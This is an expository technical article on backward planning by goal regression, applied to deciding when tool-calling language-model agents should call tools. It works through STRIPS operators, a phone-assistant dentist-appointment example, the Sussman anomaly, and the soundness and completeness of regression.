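# Backward planning from a goal as a way to decide when AI agents call tools

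## Tool-calling agents and planning problems

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write text and also act by using tools. A *tool* is a function outside the model that the agent can call with arguments, such as a web search, a database query or a command that sends a message. A *tool call* is one use of a tool with specific arguments, together with the tool's response.

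Even small requests often need several calls that depend on each other. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) describe a user who wants Monday's forecast for Paris and Nice, and Tuesday's for Nice. With basic tools this takes seven calls: two to look up the cities' coordinates, two to turn the weekdays into dates, and three to get the forecasts. The agent can't request a forecast until it has the city's coordinates and the date.

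In most agents, the language model chooses each tool call in turn, based on the conversation so far. Automated planning is a much older branch of artificial intelligence. A planner takes a description of the present situation, the goal and the available actions, and computes a sequence of actions that leads from the situation to the goal. Backward planning starts at the goal. It finds an action that would bring about a missing condition, then identifies what that action needs first, and repeats this until it reaches conditions that already hold.

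### The tool-calling loop

An application describes a tool to a model with a *schema*, a short structured description of how to format a call. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* uses a weather tool as an example. Its schema contains a name (`get_weather`), a one-line description, and two arguments: a location, written as city and country, and a unit, which must be Celsius or Fahrenheit. The application sends this schema to the model along with the user's request.

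Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop in which the model outputs a structured request with a tool's name and arguments. The application runs the tool (Anthropic's own servers run some, such as web search) and adds the result to the conversation. The model then runs again on the longer conversation and outputs either another request, which continues the loop, or a final answer, which ends it. A single mechanism, the model's next output, therefore determines which tool to call, with what arguments, when to call it, and when to stop.

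The loop took its familiar shape in *ReAct*, where Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave PaLM-540B, a Google language model, one to six worked examples containing written "thoughts" as well as actions and observations. In their notation, an agent at step $t$ has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ of the observations and actions so far, and it picks its next action by a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. ReAct adds any piece of language to the set of possible actions. A thought is then an action that changes nothing outside the agent but joins the context, where it can influence later steps. The policy has no separate input for a goal, so the user's request affects the choice of action only as part of the context.

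On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, ReAct's success rate was 34 percentage points above that of agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several Wikipedia passages, Yao and colleagues attributed 47% of a sample of ReAct's failed runs to reasoning errors. In one frequent error specific to ReAct, the model got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions.

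Agents still use the ReAct loop, but the original explanation for why it worked is in some doubt. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed its performance to the close similarity between the worked examples and the task, and found no benefit from interleaving thoughts with actions in itself. Changes as small as substituting synonyms could disrupt its performance. These findings apply more to prompting at that time than to current systems, because developers now train models directly on tool calls.

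A schema covers the format of a call and little else. In the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which servers offer tools to language models, a tool definition may contain a name, a title, a description, icons, a schema for the input, an optional one for the output, and optional annotations about behaviour. It has no field for what must be true before the call can work, or for what the call changes. Developers can include this information in the free-text description, and OpenAI recommends using the prompt to say when to use each function and when not to. The model must then interpret the prose correctly every time. A description that states a tool's preconditions and effects in a form a program can use is a *contract*. Developers can write contracts by hand, and *Contract2Tool* (2026) investigates whether software can learn them from evidence about the tools.

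Without contracts, an agent may have to discover the dependencies through failed calls. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated phone built at Apple with 34 tools, many of which depend on the phone's settings. Sending a message requires cellular service, and switching on cellular service requires low battery mode to be off. In one run, the agent looks up a contact, tries to send the message, gets a connection error, switches on cellular service and sends the message on the second try.

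Models do not always recover this way, and trial and error only helps if the model acts on the error. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) describes a run on the same simulated phone with Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, a small open model. The user wanted location access restored. The model's prompt included a hint to turn off low battery mode first, plus suggestions from a stored graph of tools. The model skipped this step, received a permission error that cited low battery mode, and told the user it could not change the phone's settings. With the hint but not the graph suggestions, the same model solved the task. This single run does not show how often such failures happen.

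### Writing the plan first

Some systems have the language model write a plan before it calls any tools. Shrestha and colleagues name HuggingGPT, ReWOO and LLMCompiler as examples. In each, the plan is a breakdown of the task or a graph of which calls depend on which. For the weather request, such a graph would have arrows from the lookups and date conversions to the forecasts. A person or a program can inspect the plan before any tool runs, which is impossible when the model chooses each call only after the previous one has returned.

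A plan written in advance can still be wrong. Shrestha and colleagues argue that plan-first agents and ReAct-style agents share a weakness. In both, the language model interprets the request and constructs the sequence of tool calls, so nothing guarantees that a call's inputs will be available when it runs. A model that would try to send a message with cellular service off can just as easily include that mistake in a plan. Catching the mistake before the plan runs requires an exact description of what each action needs and does, and a test of whether the plan will work.

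### What a planning problem is

Planning research has had such an account since STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Fikes and Nilsson described in *STRIPS* (1971). They built it for a robot cart that rolled between rooms and pushed boxes. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recall that the laboratory called the robot Shakey because its television camera trembled whenever it moved. STRIPS searched for a sequence of actions that would turn the current arrangement of robot and boxes into one where a given goal held.

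The lasting contribution of STRIPS was a way around the frame problem, the difficulty of representing what an action leaves unchanged. Cordell Green, a colleague, had already used a theorem prover to plan for the robot, but his system needed special axioms for everything that an action left alone. If the robot moved, the prover might have to prove again that a box was still where it had been. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), the technical note that preceded the article, avoided this by giving each action a list of what it adds to the description of the world and a list of what it deletes, and assuming that everything else stays as it was.

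The note also separates an *operator*, the description of an action that the planner reasons with, from the routine that moves the robot. Similarly, a contract describes what a tool does, so the planner can try out the contract repeatedly without running the tool and sending anyone a message.

In the version now standard, a planning problem has four parts, $\langle F, A, I, G \rangle$. $F$ is the set of *facts* that can be true or false. A *state* is the set of facts that hold at a given moment; $I$ is the *initial state*, and the *goal* $G$ is a set of facts that must hold at the end. $A$ is the set of operators. Each operator $a$ has *preconditions* $\mathrm{pre}(a)$, which must hold before the action can be carried out, *add effects* $\mathrm{add}(a)$, which it makes true, and *delete effects* $\mathrm{del}(a)$, which it makes false. Carrying out $a$ in a state $s$ gives the new state

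$$\gamma(s, a) = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a).$$

In words: take the old state, strike out the deleted facts, put in the added ones. A *plan* is a sequence of operators $\langle a_1, \dots, a_n \rangle$. Starting from $s_0 = I$, with $s_i = \gamma(s_{i-1}, a_i)$, the plan is *valid* if

$$\mathrm{pre}(a_i) \subseteq s_{i-1} \text{ for every step } i, \quad \text{and} \quad G \subseteq s_n.$$

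In a valid plan, every action's preconditions must hold when it runs, and the whole goal must hold at the end. A plan is invalid if any goal fact is false at the end, even if that fact was true earlier. A valid plan may still contain unnecessary steps.

A state in this form lists only what is true. Under the *closed-world assumption*, every fact not listed is false. The original STRIPS did not make this assumption. Its states were collections of logical formulas, and a theorem prover tested whether the goal followed from them. In the note's worked example, the robot has to bring one object to a certain place and move another away from where it stands. To establish that the second object had left, the prover needed an extra formula saying that an object in one place is not in a different place. Under the closed-world assumption, the planner could have inferred this because the state no longer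 listed the object at its old place.

The assumption is convenient, but it leaves a planner unable to distinguish what is false from what nobody has checked. If the list for a phone does not mention cellular service, the planner assumes the service is off.

### The dentist appointment

Consider a phone assistant whose user asks it to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM and text the clinic. The calendar half of this example comes from Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, and the texting half is a simplified version of the phone in *ToolSandbox*. At the start five facts hold: `date`, `description`, `new_time`, `clinic_name` and `normal_power`. The goal is `event_moved` and `text_sent`. The tools have these contracts:

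| Tool | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_events` | `date`, `description` | `event_id` | none |
| `update_event` | `event_id`, `new_time` | `event_moved` | none |
| `find_contact` | `clinic_name` | `phone_number` | none |
| `cellular_on` | `normal_power` | `cellular` | none |
| `send_text` | `phone_number`, `cellular` | `text_sent` | none |
| `low_power_on` | none | `low_power` | `normal_power`, `cellular` |

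The assistant also has `create_event` and `delete_event`, which the task does not need.

Two of the facts, `cellular` and `event_moved`, describe the phone and its calendar. The other three, `date`, `event_id` and `phone_number`, record that the assistant has a piece of information, but not what it is. Shrestha and colleagues model tools the same way. Their planner tracks whether a latitude is available, but not which city it belongs to, because the values are unknown until the calls return. This kind of model doesn't distinguish correct values from wrong ones, so a search that found the wrong appointment would still add `event_id`.

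One valid plan is `search_events`, `update_event`, `find_contact`, `cellular_on`, `send_text`. The first call adds the event's identifier, which the second needs. The third and fourth supply the phone number and the connection for the fifth. At the end, both goal facts are in the state. The calendar calls and the texting calls do not interact, so the same five calls make a valid plan in 20 different orders. The only requirements are that `update_event` comes after `search_events`, and `send_text` comes after both `find_contact` and `cellular_on`.

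`low_power_on` can make the goal unreachable, and it has no preconditions, so the assistant can call it at any time. Calling it before `cellular_on` removes `normal_power`, which `cellular_on` needs. Calling it between `cellular_on` and `send_text` removes the connection that the text needs. In both cases the text can never be sent, because no tool in the table restores `normal_power`. Real phones, and the one in *ToolSandbox*, let the user turn low battery mode off again. Calling `low_power_on` after `send_text` does no harm to the goal. Delete effects allow an earlier call to ruin a later one, and Babu and Iyer's model has no counterpart to this tool because its calls only add facts.

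Calling `create_event` would leave the old dentist appointment in the calendar. This mistake is less obvious because the user wants an appointment at 4 PM, and creating one seems to match the wording of the request.

In the ordinary loop, the model chooses each of these calls from the conversation and the schemas, and a good model may well get all five right. A planner would instead derive them by *goal regression*. It starts from the final goal, computes what must be true before an action for that goal to be true afterward, and repeats the step with those conditions as the new goal. The open question is whether the model's judgment or a computation from the goal should decide the next call.

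## Goal regression: working backward from the goal through actions

In *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents*, Pollock traces the idea behind goal regression back at least to Aristotle. For example, someone who wants to light a fire can strike a match, provided they have a match and some tinder. Getting the match and the tinder then becomes the new goal. A program can work backward in the same way by calculating with sets of facts, if every action has listed preconditions, add effects and delete effects.

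### The relevance test and the formula

A *subgoal* $g$ is a set of facts that a plan still has to achieve. The final goal $G$ is the first subgoal. An action $a$ is *relevant* to $g$ if

$$g \cap \mathrm{add}(a) \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad g \cap \mathrm{del}(a) = \emptyset.$$

In words, a relevant action makes at least one fact in the subgoal true and makes none of them false. If that action comes last, the facts that must hold just before it are

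$$\mathrm{regr}(g, a) = (g \setminus \mathrm{add}(a)) \cup \mathrm{pre}(a).$$

Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)*, use this definition in a planner that learns reusable rules from solved problems.

In the dentist example, the goal is {`event_moved`, `text_sent`}. Suppose `send_text` is the last call. It adds `text_sent`, so the formula removes that fact, which doesn't need to be true beforehand. The call doesn't change the calendar, so `event_moved` must already be true and stays in the set. The formula also adds the preconditions `phone_number` and `cellular`, because the call can't work without them. The new subgoal is {`event_moved`, `phone_number`, `cellular`}.

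An action that deletes a needed fact can't come last, whatever the state before it. `low_power_on` switches cellular service off, so `cellular` is false right after it. Another action would have to restore the connection later in the plan. The test therefore excludes `low_power_on` only from the last position, and it may still be relevant earlier.

Helmert and Röger (2025), in *Progression and Regression Search*, lecture slides from the University of Basel, include the test's ban on deletions in the definition of regression but treat the requirement to add something as an optimization. If an action adds nothing in $g$, the formula gives $g \cup \mathrm{pre}(a)$, which contains everything in $g$. Any plan that reaches this set has already reached $g$, so the action is unnecessary.

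Regression gives exactly the right conditions, neither too many nor too few. For any state $s$ and any action $a$ that deletes nothing in $g$,

$$\mathrm{regr}(g, a) \subseteq s \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s \ \text{ and } \ g \subseteq \gamma(s, a).$$

After the action, a fact in $g$ is true either because the action added it or because it was already true and stayed true. Since the action deletes nothing in $g$, any fact in $g$ that was already true stays true. The state before the action must therefore contain the action's preconditions and the facts in $g$ that the action doesn't add, as the formula states. *Regression with respect to sensing actions and partial states* credits Edwin Pednault with formally proving in 1986 how regression relates to carrying out actions.

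A subgoal lists only the facts that must be true, so it stands for many states. The phone example has eleven facts, which allow 2,048 combinations, and 512 of these contain both `event_moved` and `text_sent`. Forward search starts from one complete state, while backward search starts from all 512 goal states, using those two facts to describe them.

### The algorithm

The textbook chapter *State-Space Planning* turns regression into a planner by repeating it:

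1. Start with the final goal as the subgoal $g$, and with an empty plan.
2. If the initial state contains every fact in the subgoal ($g \subseteq I$), stop and return the plan.
3. Otherwise, list the actions that are relevant to $g$. If there are none, this attempt has failed.
4. Choose one of them, put it at the front of the plan, replace $g$ with $\mathrm{regr}(g, a)$, and return to step 2.

If the goal already holds, the program stops at once with an empty plan.

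Step 4 often offers several actions, and the program can't determine in advance which of them lead to a plan. It tries one and comes back to the others if the attempt fails. Some attempts would never end. In the chapter's example, a planner keeps alternating between loading a container onto a robot and unloading it. To prevent this, the program can record the subgoals in the current attempt and abandon that attempt when a new subgoal contains all the facts of an earlier one, since the new subgoal is no easier to achieve.

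The initial state plays a small role in goal regression. The textbook section *Regression Planning* points out that the tree of possible subgoals is the same whatever the initial state is. The initial state determines when to stop, and it can help the planner estimate which subgoals are closest to being met.

### The dentist appointment, worked backward

Two actions are relevant to the final goal: `update_event`, which adds `event_moved`, and `send_text`, which adds `text_sent`. Suppose the planner chooses `send_text` as the last call. The table shows the regression from the end of the plan to its beginning.

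| Action chosen | Needed fact it adds | Subgoal before the action |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | | `event_moved`, `text_sent` |
| `send_text` | `text_sent` | `event_moved`, `phone_number`, `cellular` |
| `cellular_on` | `cellular` | `event_moved`, `phone_number`, `normal_power` |
| `find_contact` | `phone_number` | `event_moved`, `clinic_name`, `normal_power` |
| `update_event` | `event_moved` | `event_id`, `new_time`, `clinic_name`, `normal_power` |
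| `search_events` | `event_id` | `date`, `description`, `new_time`, `clinic_name`, `normal_power` |

Each row replaces one fact with the preconditions of the action that adds it and keeps the others. `event_moved` stays in the subgoal through three regressions, until the planner chooses `update_event`. All five facts in the bottom row hold at the start, so the planner stops there. It found the calls in reverse order, so the plan runs from the bottom of the table to the top: `search_events`, `update_event`, `find_contact`, `cellular_on`, `send_text`.

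The planner had other options. After `send_text`, for instance, it could have chosen `update_event` or `find_contact` instead of `cellular_on`. In this example, every sequence of choices succeeds, and together the sequences produce the 20 valid orders of the five calls.

The table also shows why each call is in the plan. `search_events` supplies the identifier that `update_event` needs, and `cellular_on` supplies the connection for `send_text`. Pollock stores these reasons in the plan as *causal links*, which help a planner repair the plan when a step fails to achieve its purpose.

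Delete effects can force an order. Suppose the user also wants the phone in low battery mode at the end, so the goal is {`event_moved`, `text_sent`, `low_power`}. If the planner puts `send_text` last, the subgoal before it contains both `low_power` and `cellular`. Only `low_power_on` adds `low_power`, and it deletes `cellular`. Regressing through `cellular_on` doesn't help, because that replaces `cellular` in the subgoal with `normal_power`, which `low_power_on` also deletes. The planner therefore has to place `low_power_on` after `send_text`. *Regression Planning* has a similar case with a robot that must bring a man his coffee and also end up holding coffee itself. Delivering a coffee leaves the robot without one, so the delivery can't be the last step.

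The planner never considers `create_event` or `delete_event`. Suppose `create_event` adds the fact `event_created` and `delete_event` adds `event_deleted`. Neither fact appears in any row of the table, so both tools fail the relevance test every time. This is true even though the assistant already has the date, description and time it needs to call `create_event`, and the tool's name resembles the user's request. In the original task, the planner likewise ignores `low_power_on` because no subgoal contains `low_power`.

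This protection depends on how the contracts are written. Calendar programs commonly return an identifier for a new event. If the contract for `create_event` listed that identifier as `event_id`, the tool would become relevant just before `update_event`. The planner could then return a plan that creates a second appointment, changes its time, and leaves the original where it was. That plan would count as valid because the fact `event_id` doesn't specify which event the identifier belongs to.

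### Regression with variables

A *lifted* planner can record this, because its facts have arguments and its operators contain variables. Suppose `update_event(?e)` requires `event_id(?e)` and `new_time` and adds `event_moved(?e)`, where `?e` can be any event. The goal is now `event_moved(dentist)`, and the planner matches it with the tool's effect by setting `?e` to `dentist`. Finding values for variables that make two expressions identical is called *unification*. The value applies throughout the operator, so the precondition `event_id(?e)` becomes `event_id(dentist)`. `create_event` is no longer relevant, because it supplies an identifier only for a new event.

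Variables also let a planner postpone a choice. In the lecture slides *State-Space Planning*, Nau (2012) gives the example of a robot hand that has to end up holding a toy block, `b1`, which may be sitting on any of 50 blocks. Without variables, the planner has to consider 50 separate actions for lifting `b1`. With a variable, the single action `unstack(b1, y)` covers them all, and `y` has no value until a later step assigns one.

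Chen and colleagues use a household robot that shows how this works over several steps. A cake is in the backyard, a dog and the robot are in the kitchen, and the goal is to have the cake in the kitchen. A lifted planner could regress the goal `at(cake, kitchen)` as follows:

| Action chosen | Subgoal before the action |
|---|---|
| `putDown(cake, kitchen)` | `atRobot(kitchen)`, `holding(cake)` |
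| `move(?x, kitchen)` | `atRobot(?x)`, `holding(cake)` |
| `pickUp(cake, ?x)` | `atRobot(?x)`, `at(cake, ?x)`, `handFree` |
| `move(?w, ?x)` | `atRobot(?w)`, `at(cake, ?x)`, `handFree` |

The second step doesn't specify where the robot comes from. The third unifies that place with the place where the robot picks up the cake. In the fourth, the planner uses a new variable name, `?w`, so that the two moves don't accidentally share a starting point. The last subgoal matches the initial state if `?w` is the kitchen and `?x` is the backyard. These values complete the plan: go to the backyard, pick up the cake, return to the kitchen and put it down. The dog never appears, because no action in the plan depends on it.

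Chen and colleagues do these steps in a different order. Their planner first finds an ordinary plan, then regresses the goal through it, and finally replaces the names with variables. This produces rules for later problems. Under one rule, a robot holding any object that belongs somewhere else moves there and puts the object down.

### Regression as rewriting a question

A plain set of facts can't express every condition. Suppose a messaging tool needs a phone number and works over either a cellular or a Wi-Fi connection. Regression then has to produce a condition that contains "or". Rintanen, in *Regression for Classical and Nondeterministic Planning*, gives a general method that works on logical formulas. It replaces each fact $f$ in the goal with

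$$(a \text{ makes } f \text{ true}) \ \lor \ (f \land \neg\,(a \text{ makes } f \text{ false}))$$

and then adds the action's preconditions. In words: $f$ holds afterward if the action brings it about, or if it held already and the action doesn't undo it. For the messaging tool and the goal `text_sent`, the result is

$$\texttt{phone\_number} \land (\texttt{cellular} \lor \texttt{wifi} \lor \texttt{text\_sent}).$$

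The last alternative covers the case where the text had already been sent. Pednault (1988) dealt with such actions, whose effects depend on the circumstances, in *Synthesizing plans that contain actions with context-dependent effects*. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (2025) applies the same replacement to actions that still contain variables.

The set formula is a special case of this method. If the action adds a fact, the replacement turns that fact into "true", and it drops out. If the action leaves a fact alone, the fact stays as it is. If the action deletes a fact, the replacement turns it into "false". The subgoal requires all its facts together, so it becomes impossible, which is why the set formula bans deletions.

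As Rintanen notes, computer scientists had used the same substitution to reason about programs. If a program adds 1 to $x$, and $x$ must be greater than 5 afterward, then $x + 1$ must be greater than 5 beforehand, so $x$ must start above 4. Chen and colleagues list Richard Waldinger's 1977 work, which covered both programs and plans, among the sources of goal regression. *Achieving Several Goals Simultaneously* (Waldinger, 1981), a reprint of that work, proposed making a plan for one goal and then modifying it to achieve a second goal as well. Its examples included a program that swaps the values of two variables and a puzzle with blocks. Regression shows what the second goal requires at each earlier point in the existing plan, and therefore where new steps could go.

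Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, formulated regression in the situation calculus, a logical language for describing change. De Giacomo and Levesque explain how it works in *Progression and Regression Using Sensors*. The constant $S_0$ stands for the initial situation, and $do(a, s)$ for the situation that results from doing action $a$ in situation $s$. For each property that can change, one axiom specifies when it holds after an action in terms of what held before. In their example, an object is broken after an action in three cases: the action was dropping it and it is fragile, the action was exploding a bomb near it, or it was already broken and the action was not repairing it.

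Now take a question about a later situation: is a vase broken after a robot drops it and then repairs a lamp? Repairing the lamp does nothing for the vase, so the axiom reduces this to whether the vase was broken after the drop. Applying the axiom again gives

$$\mathit{Broken}(\mathit{vase}, do(\mathit{repair}(\mathit{lamp}), do(\mathit{drop}(\mathit{vase}), S_0))) \iff \mathit{Fragile}(\mathit{vase}) \lor \mathit{Broken}(\mathit{vase}, S_0).$$

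The right-hand side refers only to the initial state, so a program can evaluate it using a database of initial facts, without simulating either action. Here, regression is used to work out the consequences of a given sequence of actions. A planner uses the same operation to find a sequence.

Regression is also useful while a plan is running. Once the phone assistant has moved the appointment, the rest of its plan needs only `event_moved`, `clinic_name` and `normal_power`, so it can ignore changes to anything else. *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms* (Little and Muise, 2026) applies this principle in an execution monitor, a program that checks whether a plan can still succeed after something unexpected happens. The paper's problems included axioms that derive some facts from others. Exact regression takes a lot of computation with such axioms, so the monitor used conditions that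 are enough for success but may be stricter than necessary. These conditions still cut the number of variables the monitor had to consider by up to 70%, and in several test domains the monitor recovered from unexpected changes more than half the time.

### Methods that resemble goal regression

*Backward chaining* is a way of drawing conclusions from rules, used in expert systems and the programming language Prolog. Suppose one rule is that a customer gets a refund if the order is late and the customer is a member. To prove that a customer gets a refund, the program looks for a rule with that conclusion and then tries to prove both conditions. This resembles regression, except that all the facts concern the same moment, so proving that the order is late can't end the customer's membership. The program therefore doesn't need to check for deletions, and it produces a proof rather than a planner's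 sequence of actions. The two methods are nearly the same in a tool model where calls only add facts, such as Babu and Iyer's, but they differ once a tool like `low_power_on` can undo what another has done.

*Means-ends analysis* was the method of the General Problem Solver, a program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. *Readings in Planning* (Allen, Hendler and Tate, 1990) places their paper on it first in its chapter on the beginnings of planning. As described by Nilsson and Fikes, who adopted the strategy for STRIPS, the program compares the present state with the goal, picks an operator that would reduce the difference, and tries to make that operator applicable. It then applies the operator and compares the new state with the goal. An operator chosen this way may end up at the beginning, middle or end of the finished plan. In regression, the planner puts each chosen action directly before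 the steps already found, and uses the initial state only to decide when to stop and, optionally, which subgoals to try first.

The original STRIPS program is therefore an awkward example of backward planning, although regression planners now use its operators. It kept a list of goals and worked on the first. When it chose an operator, it put that operator's preconditions at the head of the list, without adding the other facts that had to stay true. In the phone example, choosing `send_text` would give the subgoal {`phone_number`, `cellular`}, where regression gives {`event_moved`, `phone_number`, `cellular`}. *State-Space Planning* adds a second difference: STRIPS committed to applying an operator as soon as its preconditions held, and did not revisit that choice. If the user wanted low battery mode on at the end, such a program could achieve that goal first and then be unable to send the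 text. Reversing the order of the goals would solve this problem, but *Interacting Goals and Their Use* (Tate, 1975) reported that means-ends problem solvers could not handle some kinds of interaction between goals.

*Hierarchical planning* splits a large task into smaller ones, following a recipe that someone has supplied, until it reaches individual actions. A recipe for "reschedule an appointment" might consist of finding the event, changing its time and telling the other party. Regression needs no recipe because it derives the steps from what each action requires and changes. A language model that responds to a request by listing subtasks is therefore not necessarily planning backward. Its list could come from a familiar recipe, and may leave out a step that a particular tool's preconditions require.

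*Backward induction*, used in game theory, also starts at the end. It assigns a value to each final position of a game, then works out the value of each earlier position from the best move available there. It passes numbers backward, whereas regression passes conditions. The regressed subgoal {`event_moved`, `phone_number`, `cellular`} lists the conditions under which sending the text would complete the task. It leaves out how much the call costs, how likely it is to fail, and whether the result is worth having.

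## What regression guarantees and where it breaks down

Backward planning by regression is *sound*, meaning that every plan it returns is valid, and *complete*, meaning that a thorough search will find a valid plan if one exists. Both guarantees apply to the actions as described to the planner, so they hold for a real phone or calendar only if those descriptions are accurate.

### Why the guarantees hold

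Regression planning is sound because each regression step is exact. If a state contains $\mathrm{regr}(g, a)$, then $a$ can run there and $g$ holds afterward. The planner stops when the initial state contains its latest subgoal, so the plan's first action can run. That action leads to a state containing the next subgoal, so the second action can run too, and so on up to the final goal. Rintanen proved that regression is also exact for goals that contain "or" and for actions whose effects depend on the state they run in, so the argument covers those cases as well.

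Regression is complete if the planner tries every relevant action at every step, because it will eventually try the actions of a shortest valid plan. The last action in such a plan deletes no goal fact, because the whole goal holds at the end. (This assumes that no action both adds and deletes the same fact.) It must also add a goal fact, since otherwise the goal would already hold before it and the plan would not need it. The last action therefore passes the relevance test, and the state before it contains the regressed subgoal. The remaining actions are a shortest plan for that subgoal, so the same argument applies to them.

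The planner can abandon attempts that loop without losing completeness, because a shortest plan contains no loops. Since the phone example has only 2,048 possible subgoals, abandoning these attempts also ensures that the search ends, so the planner can report when no plan exists. Bylander (1994) uses a similar count in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* to limit the length of plans. With $n$ facts, a plan of $2^n$ or more steps must visit some state twice, and the planner can remove the steps between the two visits.

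### When the descriptions are wrong

The original STRIPS described states with logical formulas of any kind, which made it easy to write operators that looked right but led to false conclusions. Suppose a phone's description contains `cellular` and the formula "`cellular` or `wifi`", and Wi-Fi is off. The operator `low_power_on` deletes `cellular`, but the longer formula isn't on its delete list, so it stays, and the planner wrongly concludes that the phone still has a connection.

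In 1987 Vladimir Lifschitz worked out a semantics for STRIPS that rules this out. As Bylander summarizes it, a compound formula may appear in a description only if it is true in every state. The extra formula in the STRIPS note's example, that an object in one place is not in another, meets this condition, but "`cellular` or `wifi`" does not.

Abdulaziz and Lammich's *Semantics of AI Planning Languages* puts Lifschitz's theory into a form that the proof assistant Isabelle can check. In *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, an operator is sound for a real action if, in every state where the operator's preconditions hold, the action is possible, makes all the added facts true and all the deleted facts false, and leaves every other fact unchanged. If every operator is sound and the initial description is true, then any plan that is valid in the formal model will run in the world and produce the predicted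 result.

Regression needs accurate tool contracts, which is a lot to ask. Suppose the contract for `low_power_on` omits that it turns off cellular service. A planner with the goal {`low_power`, `text_sent`} could then return `find_contact`, `cellular_on`, `low_power_on`, `send_text`. This plan is valid according to the contracts, but the text fails on the phone because cellular service is off. A contract that is too strict can instead prevent the planner from finding a plan that would work. If `send_text` also works over Wi-Fi but its contract requires `cellular`, every plan the planner returns will still work, but it will find no plan on a phone with only Wi-Fi.

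The initial description must also be true, including the closed-world assumption that unlisted facts are false. For agents with incomplete knowledge, *Regression with respect to sensing actions and partial states* presents a version of regression that requires less computation but can miss plans.

Real tools can also fail for reasons their contracts don't list, such as a network timeout. Rintanen extends regression to actions with several possible outcomes by regressing the goal through each outcome and requiring all the resulting conditions to hold. If `send_text` might do nothing, regressing `text_sent` through it gives a condition that includes `text_sent` itself, so the call guarantees a sent text only if the text had already been sent. An ordinary planner avoids this problem by assuming that the call succeeds.

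### When goals conflict

If the user wants to text the clinic and leave the phone in low battery mode, the goal is {`low_power`, `text_sent`}. These conditions conflict because the phone can't send the text once low battery mode is on.

Regression starts from the end of the plan, where two actions are relevant. Here is what happens if the planner chooses `send_text` as the last call:

| Action chosen | Subgoal before the action |
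|---|---|
| none yet | `low_power`, `text_sent` |
| `send_text` | `low_power`, `phone_number`, `cellular` |
| `cellular_on` | `low_power`, `phone_number`, `normal_power` |
| `find_contact` | `low_power`, `clinic_name`, `normal_power` |

The initial state lacks `low_power`, and the only tool that adds it deletes `normal_power`. No tool adds either of the other two facts, so this attempt fails. Choosing `find_contact` before `cellular_on` leads to the same last row. Every branch that ends in `send_text` therefore fails, and `low_power_on` has to be the last call. That leaves the subgoal {`text_sent`}, and the planner completes the plan: `find_contact`, `cellular_on`, `send_text`, `low_power_on`.

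A planner that handles one goal at a time can solve this problem too, if it happens to start with the text. The *Sussman anomaly*, a puzzle that Gerald Sussman identified in his doctoral research, is harder because neither order works. Blocks A and B are on a table, and block C is on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The planner may move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it.

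If the planner begins with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B. To put B on C, it then has to take A off B, which undoes the goal it has just achieved. If it begins with "B on C" instead, it can put B on C in one move, but C is still on A, so A is at the bottom of the pile. To free A, the planner has to take B off C, which again undoes its work.

The shortest solution is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. The first and third moves serve the goal "A on B", and the second serves "B on C", so the planner has to interrupt its work on one goal to achieve the other.

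Regression over the whole goal set handles this correctly. In Bylander's encoding of the puzzle, moving A from the table onto B requires A to be on the table and both A and B to be clear, meaning nothing is on top of them. The other moves have similar preconditions.

| Action chosen | Subgoal before the action |
|---|---|
| none yet | `on(A,B)`, `on(B,C)` |
| move A from the table onto B | `on(B,C)`, `clear(A)`, `on(A,table)`, `clear(B)` |
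| move B from the table onto C | `clear(A)`, `on(A,table)`, `clear(B)`, `on(B,table)`, `clear(C)` |
| move C from A to the table | `on(A,table)`, `clear(B)`, `on(B,table)`, `clear(C)`, `on(C,A)` |

The five facts in the bottom row are exactly the initial state. After the planner's first choice, the subgoal still contains `on(B,C)` alongside the new conditions for moving A, so the planner can work on either without finishing the other first.

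A planner can also treat the goals separately and still succeed if it interleaves the steps afterward. In the approach Pollock describes, the planner makes a plan for each goal, since a single action rarely achieves two goals at once. It then merges the plans and looks for *destructive interference*, where a step in one plan spoils the other. In Sussman's puzzle, the separate plans are "C to the table, A onto B" and "B onto C". Moving A onto B would cover B, which the other plan needs to move, so B has to move first. Moving B onto C would cover C, so C has to move to the table before that. The correct order is therefore C to the table, B onto C, then A onto B.

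Conventional planners check for interference before they propose a merged plan. Pollock argued that an agent in a complex environment may be unable to complete this check, so it should propose the merged plan provisionally and withdraw it if it finds interference. He also saw an advantage in leaving the order of steps open when nothing requires a particular order. For example, a baker who needs to turn on the oven and fetch the flour can start with whichever is closer.

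### Impossible subgoals and other costs

The dead branch in the phone example contained a subgoal that no reachable state satisfies. The phone starts in normal power mode, and switching to low power ends that mode, so `low_power` and `normal_power` are never true together. Regression alone doesn't detect this, because it computes the conditions an action needs without checking whether any reachable state satisfies them.

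Sussman's puzzle also has such a branch. Suppose the planner chooses "move B from the table onto C" as the last action. This action deletes neither goal fact, so it passes the relevance test. The subgoal before it is {`on(A,B)`, `clear(B)`, `on(B,table)`, `clear(C)`}, which is impossible because it requires A to be on B and nothing to be on B. The search can still continue, for instance by moving C off B to make B clear, which requires both A and C to be on B. Every subgoal further back is also impossible, because carrying out the planned actions from a state that satisfied it would produce a state that satisfied the first impossible subgoal.

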